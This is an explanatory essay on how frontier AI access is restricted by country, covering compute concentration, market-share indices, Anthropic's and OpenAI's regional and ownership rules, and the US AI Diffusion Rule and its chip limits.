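# Restricting Access to Frontier AI by Country: Few Suppliers, National-Security Arguments and the Dispute over Motives

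## Who supplies frontier AI and how access can be withdrawn

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples, and Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek make competing models. Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier models, and most people elsewhere use them over the internet, on machines run by American or Chinese companies. Between 2024 and 2026 these companies and their governments began to decide, country by country, who may use which model. Some companies exclude whole countries in their terms of service. The US government has used export controls, which are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. China has drafted its own controls.

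Officials and companies usually cite national security as the reason for restricting a country's access to frontier AI, while critics often suspect the motive is commercial or national advantage. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how few suppliers there are, why, and what a supplier physically does to cut off a customer.

### Computing power, developers and countries

The most commonly cited figure is that two countries hold ninety per cent of the computing power that frontier AI needs. It appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to the index, American and Chinese companies also make virtually all the top-ranked models.

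CNAS took the number from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. The number is often used, but it dates from May 2025 and is a rough estimate. Epoch added up the performance of 417 clusters of AI chips by the country they are in. The United States had 74.5 per cent of the total and China 14.1, or 88.6 together, while the European Union had 4.8. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch warns that a country's true share could easily differ by five points or more. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives a similar figure for a different measure. It reports that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, wherever the centres are.

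Counting by owner makes the United States look more dominant and China's share smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with Google alone owning about a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent in late 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. Part of the gap between 14 and 5 per cent probably arises because the cluster dataset misses nearly all the chips that Google, Amazon and Microsoft design for themselves.

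OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest American developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. The median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are very uncertain, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind.

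These add up to about 6.1 million. If Google's fleet of roughly 5 million is a quarter of the world's total, the five developers use about 30 per cent of the world's total. Epoch AI also concludes that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers. Much of the rest runs advertising, recommendation systems and other companies' software. A country's share of computing power therefore measures how much it could devote to frontier work, but is only a loose guide to what it builds.

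### Measuring concentration

Economists summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one supplier's market share in per cent. A single supplier with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023.

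For a worked example one would like shares of revenue, but the public figures conflict. The Decoder reported a survey by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, in which OpenAI took about 56 per cent of large companies' spending on models. Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*, from another venture capital firm, gave OpenAI 25 per cent of business use in 2025, behind Anthropic at 32. Visits to AI websites are better documented. PPC Land, a marketing news site, published the shares that the analytics firm Similarweb measured in May 2026: ChatGPT 52.7 per cent, Gemini 27.3, Claude 8.9, DeepSeek 4.0, Grok 2.8, Microsoft Copilot 2.0 and Perplexity 1.3. Squaring and adding:

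2,777 + 745 + 79 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 3,631

That is about as concentrated as a market with 2.75 equally sized suppliers. The market was much more concentrated a year earlier, when ChatGPT's 76.4 per cent share alone contributed 5,837 to the concentration index.

Visit counts leave out software that calls a model directly, which is how many businesses use AI. Other measures give lower scores. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices in the market for model services, reports that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. The study calls the latest value "moderately concentrated", which is correct under the old 2,500 threshold but not under the current one. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates a score of only about 1,150 from traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many suppliers' models. OpenRouter's customers have already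 arranged to switch between suppliers, so their use is probably spread more widely than usual.

All these scores treat OpenAI and Google as separate suppliers. If we group the Similarweb visits by the developer's country instead, American firms have 95 per cent and China's DeepSeek has 4, and the index jumps from 3,631 to 9,041. Akimitsu finds the same divergence in a count of newly released frontier models: grouped by developer's country, they scored about 2,977 in 2023 and about 5,539 three years later, roughly what a two-to-one split between two countries would give. (The 2026 value is provisional and rests on 23 models.)

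Which number matters depends on who might withdraw access. If one company stops serving a country, customers there can go to its competitors, and the score by firm measures how much choice they have. Competition among American developers doesn't help those customers if the US government orders all of them to withdraw access.

| What the figure counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
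| Performance of AI chip clusters by location, May 2025 | 74.5% | 14.1% | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five firms) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer's country | 41% | 48% | Akimitsu |
| Traffic on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 33% | 66% | Akimitsu |
| Visits to AI websites, May 2026 | 95% | 4% | PPC Land |

The United States and China together have around nine tenths or more on every row except ownership, where the American figure covers only five firms. Their individual shares vary widely between rows, so any claim that one country "controls" frontier AI needs to specify the measure. China leads in the number of models released, though Akimitsu's count includes 164 models for a single year, and many of those must fall well short of the best. It also leads on OpenRouter, where cheap open models do well, but has a very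 small share of visits to chatbot websites.

### Why so few firms supply it

Cost is the clearest reason so few companies supply frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of the leading edge multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. Over three years it would rise 8 to 43 times, so a newcomer who raises enough money for today's frontier will have far too little for the frontier two years later. OpenAI reports that its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed roughly $50 billion to computing in 2026, about triple the year before. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 per cent of US economic output.

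Money better explains why most countries supply no frontier AI than why the United States ranks ahead of China. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a 23-fold difference, but a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the two countries' best models. The investment figures leave out state funding, so they overstate the difference in resources.

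A developer with money still needs chips, and their supply is much more concentrated than that of models. On Akimitsu's figures, three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use (an HHI of 4,174). Taiwan's TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor (8,100). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits (10,000). Several of these suppliers are outside both the United States and China, and their governments can cut off supply with export controls of their own. Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, three professors at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, think the shortage of chips is the main reason China has not matched the United States. They also doubt that a government that reserves its best models for its own citizens would sell foreigners the chips to train rival models.

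The Brussels professors also say that a lead in AI tends to reinforce itself, because leading researchers want to work with the best systems, which then help to develop their successors. This may be changing at the level of countries. The Stanford index reported by The Next Web also shows that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

AI developers use part of the revenue from today's models to pay for the next ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users. But revenue does not cover all the costs. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an industry whose borrowing runs far ahead of its earnings, and note that Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in a single round in May 2026. Sales therefore matter both as cash and as evidence that persuades investors to supply the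 rest. Whatever it believes about security, every developer has a commercial interest in keeping its foreign customers and in seeing its rivals lose theirs.

### Hosted access and possession of the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Most of the strongest American developers keep their weights private and sell hosted access, which lets customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The user's text goes to a data centre, where software checks the account before the model computes an answer and returns it.

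The provider therefore decides with every request whether to serve the customer. It can close an account, refuse connections from a country or retire a model, all with immediate effect. A government with authority over the provider can order it to do any of these things. When the US Commerce Department restricted foreign use of two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic disabled them for everyone at short notice. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that customers usually have no contractual remedy when this happens, because the provider is obeying the law. Many customers reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, and either the cloud company or the provider can cut them off.

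Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot later withdraw those copies. The developer can stop publishing new versions, and its government can ban further downloads or punish people within its reach, but a copy on a server in Nairobi or São Paulo will keep working because it doesn't rely on the developer's machines.

A country that has downloaded a model still needs hardware to run it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each they take up 2.8 terabytes, so it would take 35 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the model. A ministry or company without such hardware has to rent it, often from an American cloud provider, which can end the rental much as Anthropic can close an account. A downloaded copy also doesn't improve as the frontier advances, and how far behind open-weight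 models are varies by task. Of the things a country might import, only hosted services can be cut off overnight. A ban on chip sales stops new chips from arriving but leaves the installed ones running, so its effects build up over months and years.

### Hubs, chokepoints and surveillance

The best-known account of how a state gains power from such a position, Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), predates the current models. It argues that new members of an economic network tend to join the intermediary that already has the most connections, because a service is worth more when others use it and a central system costs less to run. Over time, a few hubs carry most of the traffic. They are hard to replace because a challenger must persuade many users to move together. Companies build these hubs for profit, but doing so also gives power to the state that has jurisdiction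 over them.

Farrell and Newman identify two ways a state can use control over a network's hub. In the chokepoint effect, it cuts its adversaries off from the hub or penalises their use of it. In the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch every inmate, it collects the information that flows through the hub. Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it. Their two main cases show why the institutions matter. The United States and its allies could both monitor the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments and exclude others from it. On the internet, the United States could monitor traffic, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other countries.

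A few firms under one or two governments control access to hosted AI, and everything a user types passes through the provider's machines. Providers can therefore see how their models are used. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding agent for espionage. Whether a government can see the same material depends on the law and the technology. CNAS (2026) reports that foreign governments fear both American access to their data and American "kill switches". It recommends confidential computing, which lets a customer run a model on sensitive data without exposing the data even to the cloud provider.

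The theory fits less well where it relies on the network itself. A bank cannot leave the payments system on its own, because the banks it deals with still use it, but a company can replace Claude with Gemini or an open-weight model without asking anyone, after some rewriting and testing. Woodward and Rogoyski, who apply the theory to AI, concede that the hub in this case is "a handful of products" and the cloud infrastructure behind them. Farrell and Newman distinguish their subject from ordinary dependence on a foreign good that has no substitute, and a frontier model looks much like that kind of good. If so, the power to exclude lasts only as long as the alternatives are clearly worse. Two rival governments also hold this power over different suppliers, and it does not extend to downloaded weights. The cloud companies are probably a better example of a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense,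 since so many developers and customers rely on the same few.

### Two arguments from security

Governments and companies draw opposite policies from these facts, and both sides appeal to security. The denial argument is that a country is safer if it keeps the best models from its rivals. Its supporters point to what the models can already do for an attacker. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic estimated, the AI system carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. A better model could help a rival find more weaknesses in more networks, conduct weapons research or speed up its own AI development. Without that model, the rival has to spend time and scarce chips catching up, while defenders can use it to find and repair the same weaknesses first. Because only a handful of companies hold the weights, a government can impose the restriction by dealing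 with them. Supporters accept the lost sales because even a few months' lead may be valuable if today's models help to build the next ones.

According to the market-share argument, a country makes itself safer by having the world depend on its AI models. Foreign customers pay for the next generation of research, build their software around the supplier's products and tend to adopt the accompanying technical standards. The supplier's government gains influence over how others use AI, as well as leverage that it would lose if they switched suppliers. American supporters can point to existing dependence. More than three-fifths of the government-backed AI projects that CNAS tracks disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company. On this view, if Washington refuses such customers, Chinese firms will supply them and China will gain the revenue and influence. Chinese officials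 could make the same case for releasing open-weight models abroad. In both cases, the argument depends on customers trusting that the supply will continue, because a government that expects to lose access has a strong reason to build on something else.

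## Company rules that exclude countries and foreign-owned firms

American developers began excluding countries from their models by contract, without a government order. A business that accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also accepts its Supported Regions Policy, which lists the countries where Anthropic offers its models. The business must answer reasonable requests to verify its identity. If Anthropic reasonably believes that a customer is breaking the policy, it can suspend the account, even if the customer has broken no country's law, and it owes nothing for any resulting losses.

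### Lists of supported countries

Developers list the countries they serve and exclude everywhere else by default. OpenAI publishes no separate list of unsupported places, but its *Supported countries and territories* omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela. Anthropic's list also omits Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen, all of which OpenAI serves, according to *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Both companies are subject to the same US law, so at least some of these exclusions are their own choice.

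A chatbot can also be unavailable in a country for reasons unrelated to security. When Anthropic opened its chatbot to 95 countries in 2023, VentureBeat reported that Canada, a close US ally, was not among them. Google's chatbot was not available there either. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks that spring because of a dispute with the Italian data-protection regulator.

OpenAI's rules depend mainly on location. OpenAI may suspend anyone who uses its services from an unsupported country or offers access to them there, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. It also blocks customers who use a payment method from outside its supported countries, and warns travellers that they may have trouble logging in. These pages do not restrict customers based on who owns them. In November 2026 OpenAI extended its checks to intermediaries. EconoTimes'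 *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that services connecting users directly to OpenAI's models now need its approval and must investigate suspected violations.

Google's Gemini app was unavailable in China, Iran and Russia in 2024. A cloud company that sells another developer's models may also have to apply that developer's list of supported countries. The terms that Anthropic (2024) set for Claude on Google's cloud, for example, limited use to the countries Anthropic supports. Microsoft, however, said in 2024 that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, from data centres outside the country. A Chinese company could therefore have access through Microsoft to a model that OpenAI would not provide to it directly.

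### OpenAI's 2024 block and China's own rules

OpenAI had never supported China, but its early checks were light, requiring a new user to have an internet address and a phone number in a permitted country. OpenAI kept detecting traffic from China on its API, the channel through which other companies' software calls its models, and on July 9, 2024 it began blocking more of that traffic. Chinese developers Baidu, Alibaba's cloud division and Zhipu AI responded by offering free usage to customers who switched to their models.

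The block changed little for the Chinese public, because China's own rules already kept ChatGPT from them. Since August 2023, under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China has generally had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. If a foreign service does not comply, the internet regulator can have it blocked. Regulators had told Chinese technology companies not to offer ChatGPT even before the measures took effect. On August 31, 2023, Baidu's Ernie Bot became the first major chatbot legally available to the general public in China.

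The measures exempt companies and research institutes that use a model internally without offering it to the public. Chinese law therefore often allows businesses, laboratories and software developers to use foreign models, so American companies' exclusions matter most to them. The exclusions also matter in Hong Kong, where the mainland's registration rule does not apply but OpenAI offers no service.

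Some Chinese companies have imposed their own bans. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* reports that Alibaba forbade its employees to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after users found hidden code in it that could flag people in China or with links to a Chinese laboratory. An Anthropic employee said the code was an experiment to stop account abuse and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), and that better safeguards had since replaced it.

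### Anthropic's ownership rule

A list based on location does not exclude a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. Anthropic closed this gap on September 4, 2025, with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, which bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever it operates. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". The Decoder noted that the ban also covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud service.

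Suppose a software company is registered and run in Singapore, where Anthropic offers its services, but a Chinese parent holds 60 per cent of its shares. The parent's stake is above 50 per cent, so Anthropic excludes the company, even if all its staff and customers are outside China.

If the Chinese parent holds only 40 per cent, the percentage test does not exclude the company, but the wider test of control still might, for example if the parent can appoint most of the directors or owns shares that carry extra votes. A second Chinese company might also hold 15 per cent, which would bring the Chinese total to 55 per cent. If the other 60 per cent belongs to a Singaporean owner who runs the business, neither test excludes the company.

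Indirect ownership is harder to calculate. If the Chinese parent owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent of the Singapore company, multiplying the stakes gives the parent only 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6). But the parent controls the holding company, which controls the Singapore company, so the control test should exclude the Singapore company however Anthropic counts the shares.

Anthropic restated these rules in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on November 12, 2026. Russian media reported them as a new ban, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November versions of the country list and found no change. The rules also apply to employees, so someone who works for a company registered in Russia cannot use Claude even while in a supported country.

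The rules do not mention nationality, so a Chinese citizen who lives in Paris and works for a French company should be eligible, though it may be less simple in practice. Anthropic began checking some users' identity documents in April 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes users who lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport and others who kept theirs. Without knowing where these people lived or worked, it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic was applying its rule correctly. By November 12, Anthropic had not published how many identity checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed.

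### The US government's affiliates rule

Less than four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the US government adopted an ownership rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, keeps lists of foreign organisations that cannot receive certain American goods, software or technology without a licence. Before this rule, a listing generally applied only to the organisation it named, so a separately incorporated subsidiary could keep buying. The affiliates rule of September 30, 2025 extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own 50 per cent or more.

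Anthropic's rule covers every company from an unsupported country, with no licences available, while the government's rule covers affiliates of particular organisations, wherever they are based. The table shows how both rules apply to a company in Singapore.

| Who owns the Singapore company | Anthropic's rule | US affiliates rule, when in force |
|---|---|---|
| 60% held by a Chinese parent on a US list | Excluded | Licence required |
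| 60% held by a Chinese parent on no list | Excluded | No added requirement |
| Exactly 50% held by a listed Chinese parent | Depends on control | Licence required |
| 40% held by a listed Chinese parent | Depends on control | Warning sign that calls for further checks |
| 60% held by a listed parent in Turkey | Ownership is no bar | Licence required |

The right-hand column applies to items under US export control. Whether using a hosted model counts as receiving such an item is a separate legal question.

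The government's rule had been in force for about six weeks when Washington suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on its rare-earth exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, without giving a reason. As of December 2026, a private company therefore applies a broad ownership test to Chinese customers while the government's narrower test is suspended.

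### The reasons Anthropic gives

Anthropic attributes its regional restrictions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks". The legal reason is clearest for Cuba, Iran and North Korea, which are under broad US embargoes. It is weaker for China, because most American trade with China is lawful. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese companies' continued use of Claude broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law. China's registration rules give Anthropic a regulatory reason not to offer a chatbot to the public there, but they do not explain why it refuses to serve a Chinese-owned company in Singapore.

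In its announcement, Anthropic argues that companies controlled by authoritarian states can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that their staff would find it hard to refuse wherever they worked. Anthropic cites no statute, but China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Chinese leaders have denied that they ask companies to spy abroad.

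The law's text establishes that the obligation exists, but not how often officials invoke it against a foreign subsidiary, and Anthropic's announcement gives no example. A subsidiary with hosted access could give officials the model's answers, software built with the model's help or use of the subsidiary's account, but not the model's weights. That access and output could be valuable to an intelligence service if the subsidiary does defence work, but much less so if it runs hotels.

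There is better evidence that some excluded companies have military connections. Anthropic says it cut off some firms that the US Department of War had designated as Chinese Military Companies. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that many Chinese companies were helping the army to adopt AI. But the rule applies equally to companies with no such connection. The espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered later the same month is evidence that Chinese state operators wanted to use Claude. It is also evidence that such rules have limits, since Anthropic had never offered Claude in China.

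The announcement gives two further reasons, both about competition between AI developers. Excluded companies could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation and could "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies.

### How much use continues

The most detailed measurement of use from excluded countries covers scientists. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted before publication. They had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to distinguish the originals from the polished versions. They applied the classifier to preprints posted up to March 2024, from a collection of about 234,000 in biology and medicine and 106,000 in fields such as physics, mathematics and computer science.

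By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent of those from countries with legal access. It had flagged between 2 and 4.5 per cent of papers from before ChatGPT's release, depending on the field and group of countries, so false alarms cannot explain the difference.

To allow for differences in subject and date, Bao and colleagues estimated a regression:

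use = β₀ + β₁ × (no legal access) + β₂ × (subject) + (month effects) + error

Here "use" is 1 if the classifier flags the preprint and 0 otherwise, and "no legal access" is 1 if none of the authors was in a supported country. β₁ is the difference in use between excluded and supported countries. If the restriction is effective, β₁ should be clearly negative.

| Period | Biology and medicine | Physics, mathematics, computing and related fields |
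|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 to February 5, 2023 | 0.0 points (standard error 0.9) | −2.1 points (1.3) |
| November 30, 2022 to March 2024 | +7.9 points (0.7) | +2.2 points (0.8) |

In the first period ChatGPT had no major public rival, so any AI help almost certainly came from it. Use was about the same in excluded countries as elsewhere, and neither estimate of the difference was statistically significant. Over the longer period, use was higher in the excluded countries, but by then scientists had other models, including legal Chinese ones after August 2023. However, the gap between China and countries with access had opened before Ernie Bot's public release.

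One explanation is that scientists who write in a foreign language need ChatGPT more, and would have used it even more without the restriction. To test this, the authors compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again 2.2 points higher where OpenAI offered no service. This comparison helps account for language, but over 80 per cent of the preprints from excluded countries came from China, so it is largely between China and a few neighbours that differ from it in many other ways.

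The study is good evidence that OpenAI's early restrictions did not keep Chinese scientists from using ChatGPT, but it can't show how much they would have used it without the restrictions. It is weak evidence about later measures, because its data end before OpenAI's block of July 2024 and two years before Anthropic's identity checks. Polishing an abstract also takes only a few requests, whereas a company that builds its products on a model sends many requests continuously, which the provider can probably detect more easily.

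Only press reports cover use by companies. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), an Investing.com summary of the Financial Times's reporting, states that employees of Ant Financial and ByteDance still used Claude ten months after the ownership rule, partly at their employers' expense. The report gives no total, so it cannot show whether such use has risen or fallen since September 2025. In response, Anthropic has stepped up efforts to find and close such accounts.

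### The cost, and the objection about competitors

When Anthropic announced the ownership rule, one of its executives told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". The company later wrote that it had given up "several hundred million". Neither figure came with a time period or a calculation. Anthropic's annualised revenue was a little over $5 billion in August 2025, so if the executive meant $100 million to $300 million a year, the rule cost between 2 and 6 per cent of sales. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, suggested in an interview published by TRT World that the immediate effect "may be modest", because Chinese companies already faced barriers to American AI and were choosing domestic models.

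Critics can object that a rule against Chinese-owned companies also shuts out Anthropic's competitors. The Financial Times thought the rule might affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which all develop their own models, and Anthropic described their ability to compete as a danger in its announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also publicly called for technology sanctions on China. Such sanctions would hold back the same rivals.

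Anthropic's terms already prohibit all customers, including American ones, from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model without its approval, so it did not need an ownership rule to forbid this. The ownership rule mainly excludes additional customers who have no such plans, such as a European carmaker with a Chinese majority shareholder. Turning them away costs Anthropic money and does little to protect it from rival developers. *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reports that the company understood that some of this business would go to its rivals, and an American rival with no ownership test is well placed to take it.

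Still, the blanket rule could have commercial value. A ban on building competing models is hard to enforce because the provider must find out how a customer uses the answers. Checking who owns the customer is usually easier. If Anthropic believes that a large Chinese technology company would use Claude to improve its own models whatever the contract said, refusing the whole company protects both Anthropic's commercial lead and the security interest it cites. The lost revenue counts against a motive of short-term profit, but it is consistent with both concern for security and a wish to stay ahead of Chinese developers.

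## The AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

Anthropic's ownership rule applies only to Anthropic's customers. The Biden administration had issued a much broader rule eight months earlier, in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It set out which countries could receive the weights of any developer's most advanced closed models and how many AI chips each country could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 replaced it with one that restricts chips and rented computing power but not models.

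### Model weights under export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first US rule to put the weights of advanced closed models under export control. It added classification 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of items that may need an export licence. 4E091 covered a model's weights if the developer kept them private and had trained the model with at least 10²⁶ computational operations.

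The bureau used training operations as a rough measure of capability, because larger models trained on more data generally perform better. A common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Suppose an American developer trains a closed model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). That takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough for 4E091 to apply.

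The bureau did not set the threshold below 10²⁶ training operations because smaller models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered their own, so controlling them would not have worked. Government experts expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities much easier. But a developer that trains more efficiently can build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

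The bureau's main security concern was that an adversary could use an advanced model to develop chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks, strengthen its armed forces or monitor its population. It thought model weights needed special protection because anyone who holds them can copy them anywhere instantly and can more easily remove the developer's safeguards. A single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model. Its evidence of evasion, however, concerned chips, which Chinese companies had bought through foreign subsidiaries.

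The rule was also meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind these controls, treats technological leadership as part of national security. An official pursuing national advantage can therefore cite security under this law, and the legal text alone does not separate the two motives.

The bureau exempted open-weight models. It knew of none above the threshold, judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models, and thought the benefits of publishing weights were, for the time being, greater than the risks. Independent researchers can test published models for safety, for example, and small companies had built many of the leading translation tools on them. As a result, the developer in the example would need permission to send its weights to one bank in Brazil, but not to publish them for the whole world, including China.

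The bureau's reasoning depended on open models staying behind. They were still behind in July 2026, at least at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5.

Progress in open models would also have loosened the control on closed ones. 4E091 exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would have taken to match the best published model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal weights weaker than those they could download. A strong open-weight release from China could therefore have freed some American closed models from the licence requirement.

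### One model and one data centre in three groups of countries

The rule put eighteen close allies in the top group. Twelve were in Europe (the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Ireland, Italy and Spain), and the others were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The bottom group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil, were in the middle group.

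The table follows the developer's model, and an order for 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in one country from each group.

| Transaction | Japan (ally) | Brazil (middle group) | China (arms embargo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights to a local company | No licence, if it meets security conditions | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused |
| Sending the weights to an American company's data centre in the country | No licence, if it meets security conditions | No licence, if it meets security conditions | Licence, normally refused |
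| Selling 20,000 H100s to a local data-centre company | No licence, but the buyer must certify how it will use them | Licence, normally granted until the country reaches its limit | Licence, normally refused |
| Using the model over the internet | No new restriction | No new restriction | No new restriction |

The rule restricted Brazilian companies' access to model weights almost as tightly as Chinese companies'. But an American or allied cloud company could store the same weights in São Paulo, so Brazilians could use the model locally through a provider that the US government trusted. A Brazilian company that trained its own closed model of this size on chips subject to US export controls would also have needed a US licence to send the weights to a company in Argentina.

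The rule restricted foreign staff less. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The rule waived the licence requirement for people who worked for American or allied companies, so a Brazilian engineer at the American developer could have kept working with the weights.

For chips, the rule used a unit called total processing performance (TPP):

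TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. The main control covers chips with at least 4,800 TPP, along with some weaker chips that have high performance for their size. The order for 20,000 H100s totals about 317 million TPP.

The Japanese buyer had to promise, among other things, not to pass the chips on to companies outside the allied group, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a model covered by 4E091. In Brazil the same order would have used 40 per cent of a national limit of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which had to last until the end of 2027. Brazil's government could have doubled the limit by giving Washington security assurances. The buyer could also have applied to become a "validated end user",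 which required strict security and came with a separate limit that was to rise from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau chose these figures to keep validated end users about a year behind the largest clusters.

Even under the national limit, Brazil could have reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about two months by putting all 50,000 chips in one cluster and running them at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. The limit would still have kept Brazil behind the frontier, which the bureau expected to keep advancing.

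The large American cloud companies could build in many countries under a single authorisation. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country.

### The objections and eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and many used the time to lobby against the rule. Nvidia argued that the rule would restrict technology already common in gaming computers and do nothing for American security. Microsoft made the market-share argument, warning that limits on friendly countries such as Switzerland and Poland would push them towards Chinese suppliers. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted to lower the number of chips that middle-group buyers could get without a licence. Each position matched the company's commercial interest. Nvidia and Microsoft wanted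 foreign customers, while Anthropic competes with foreign developers for computing power.

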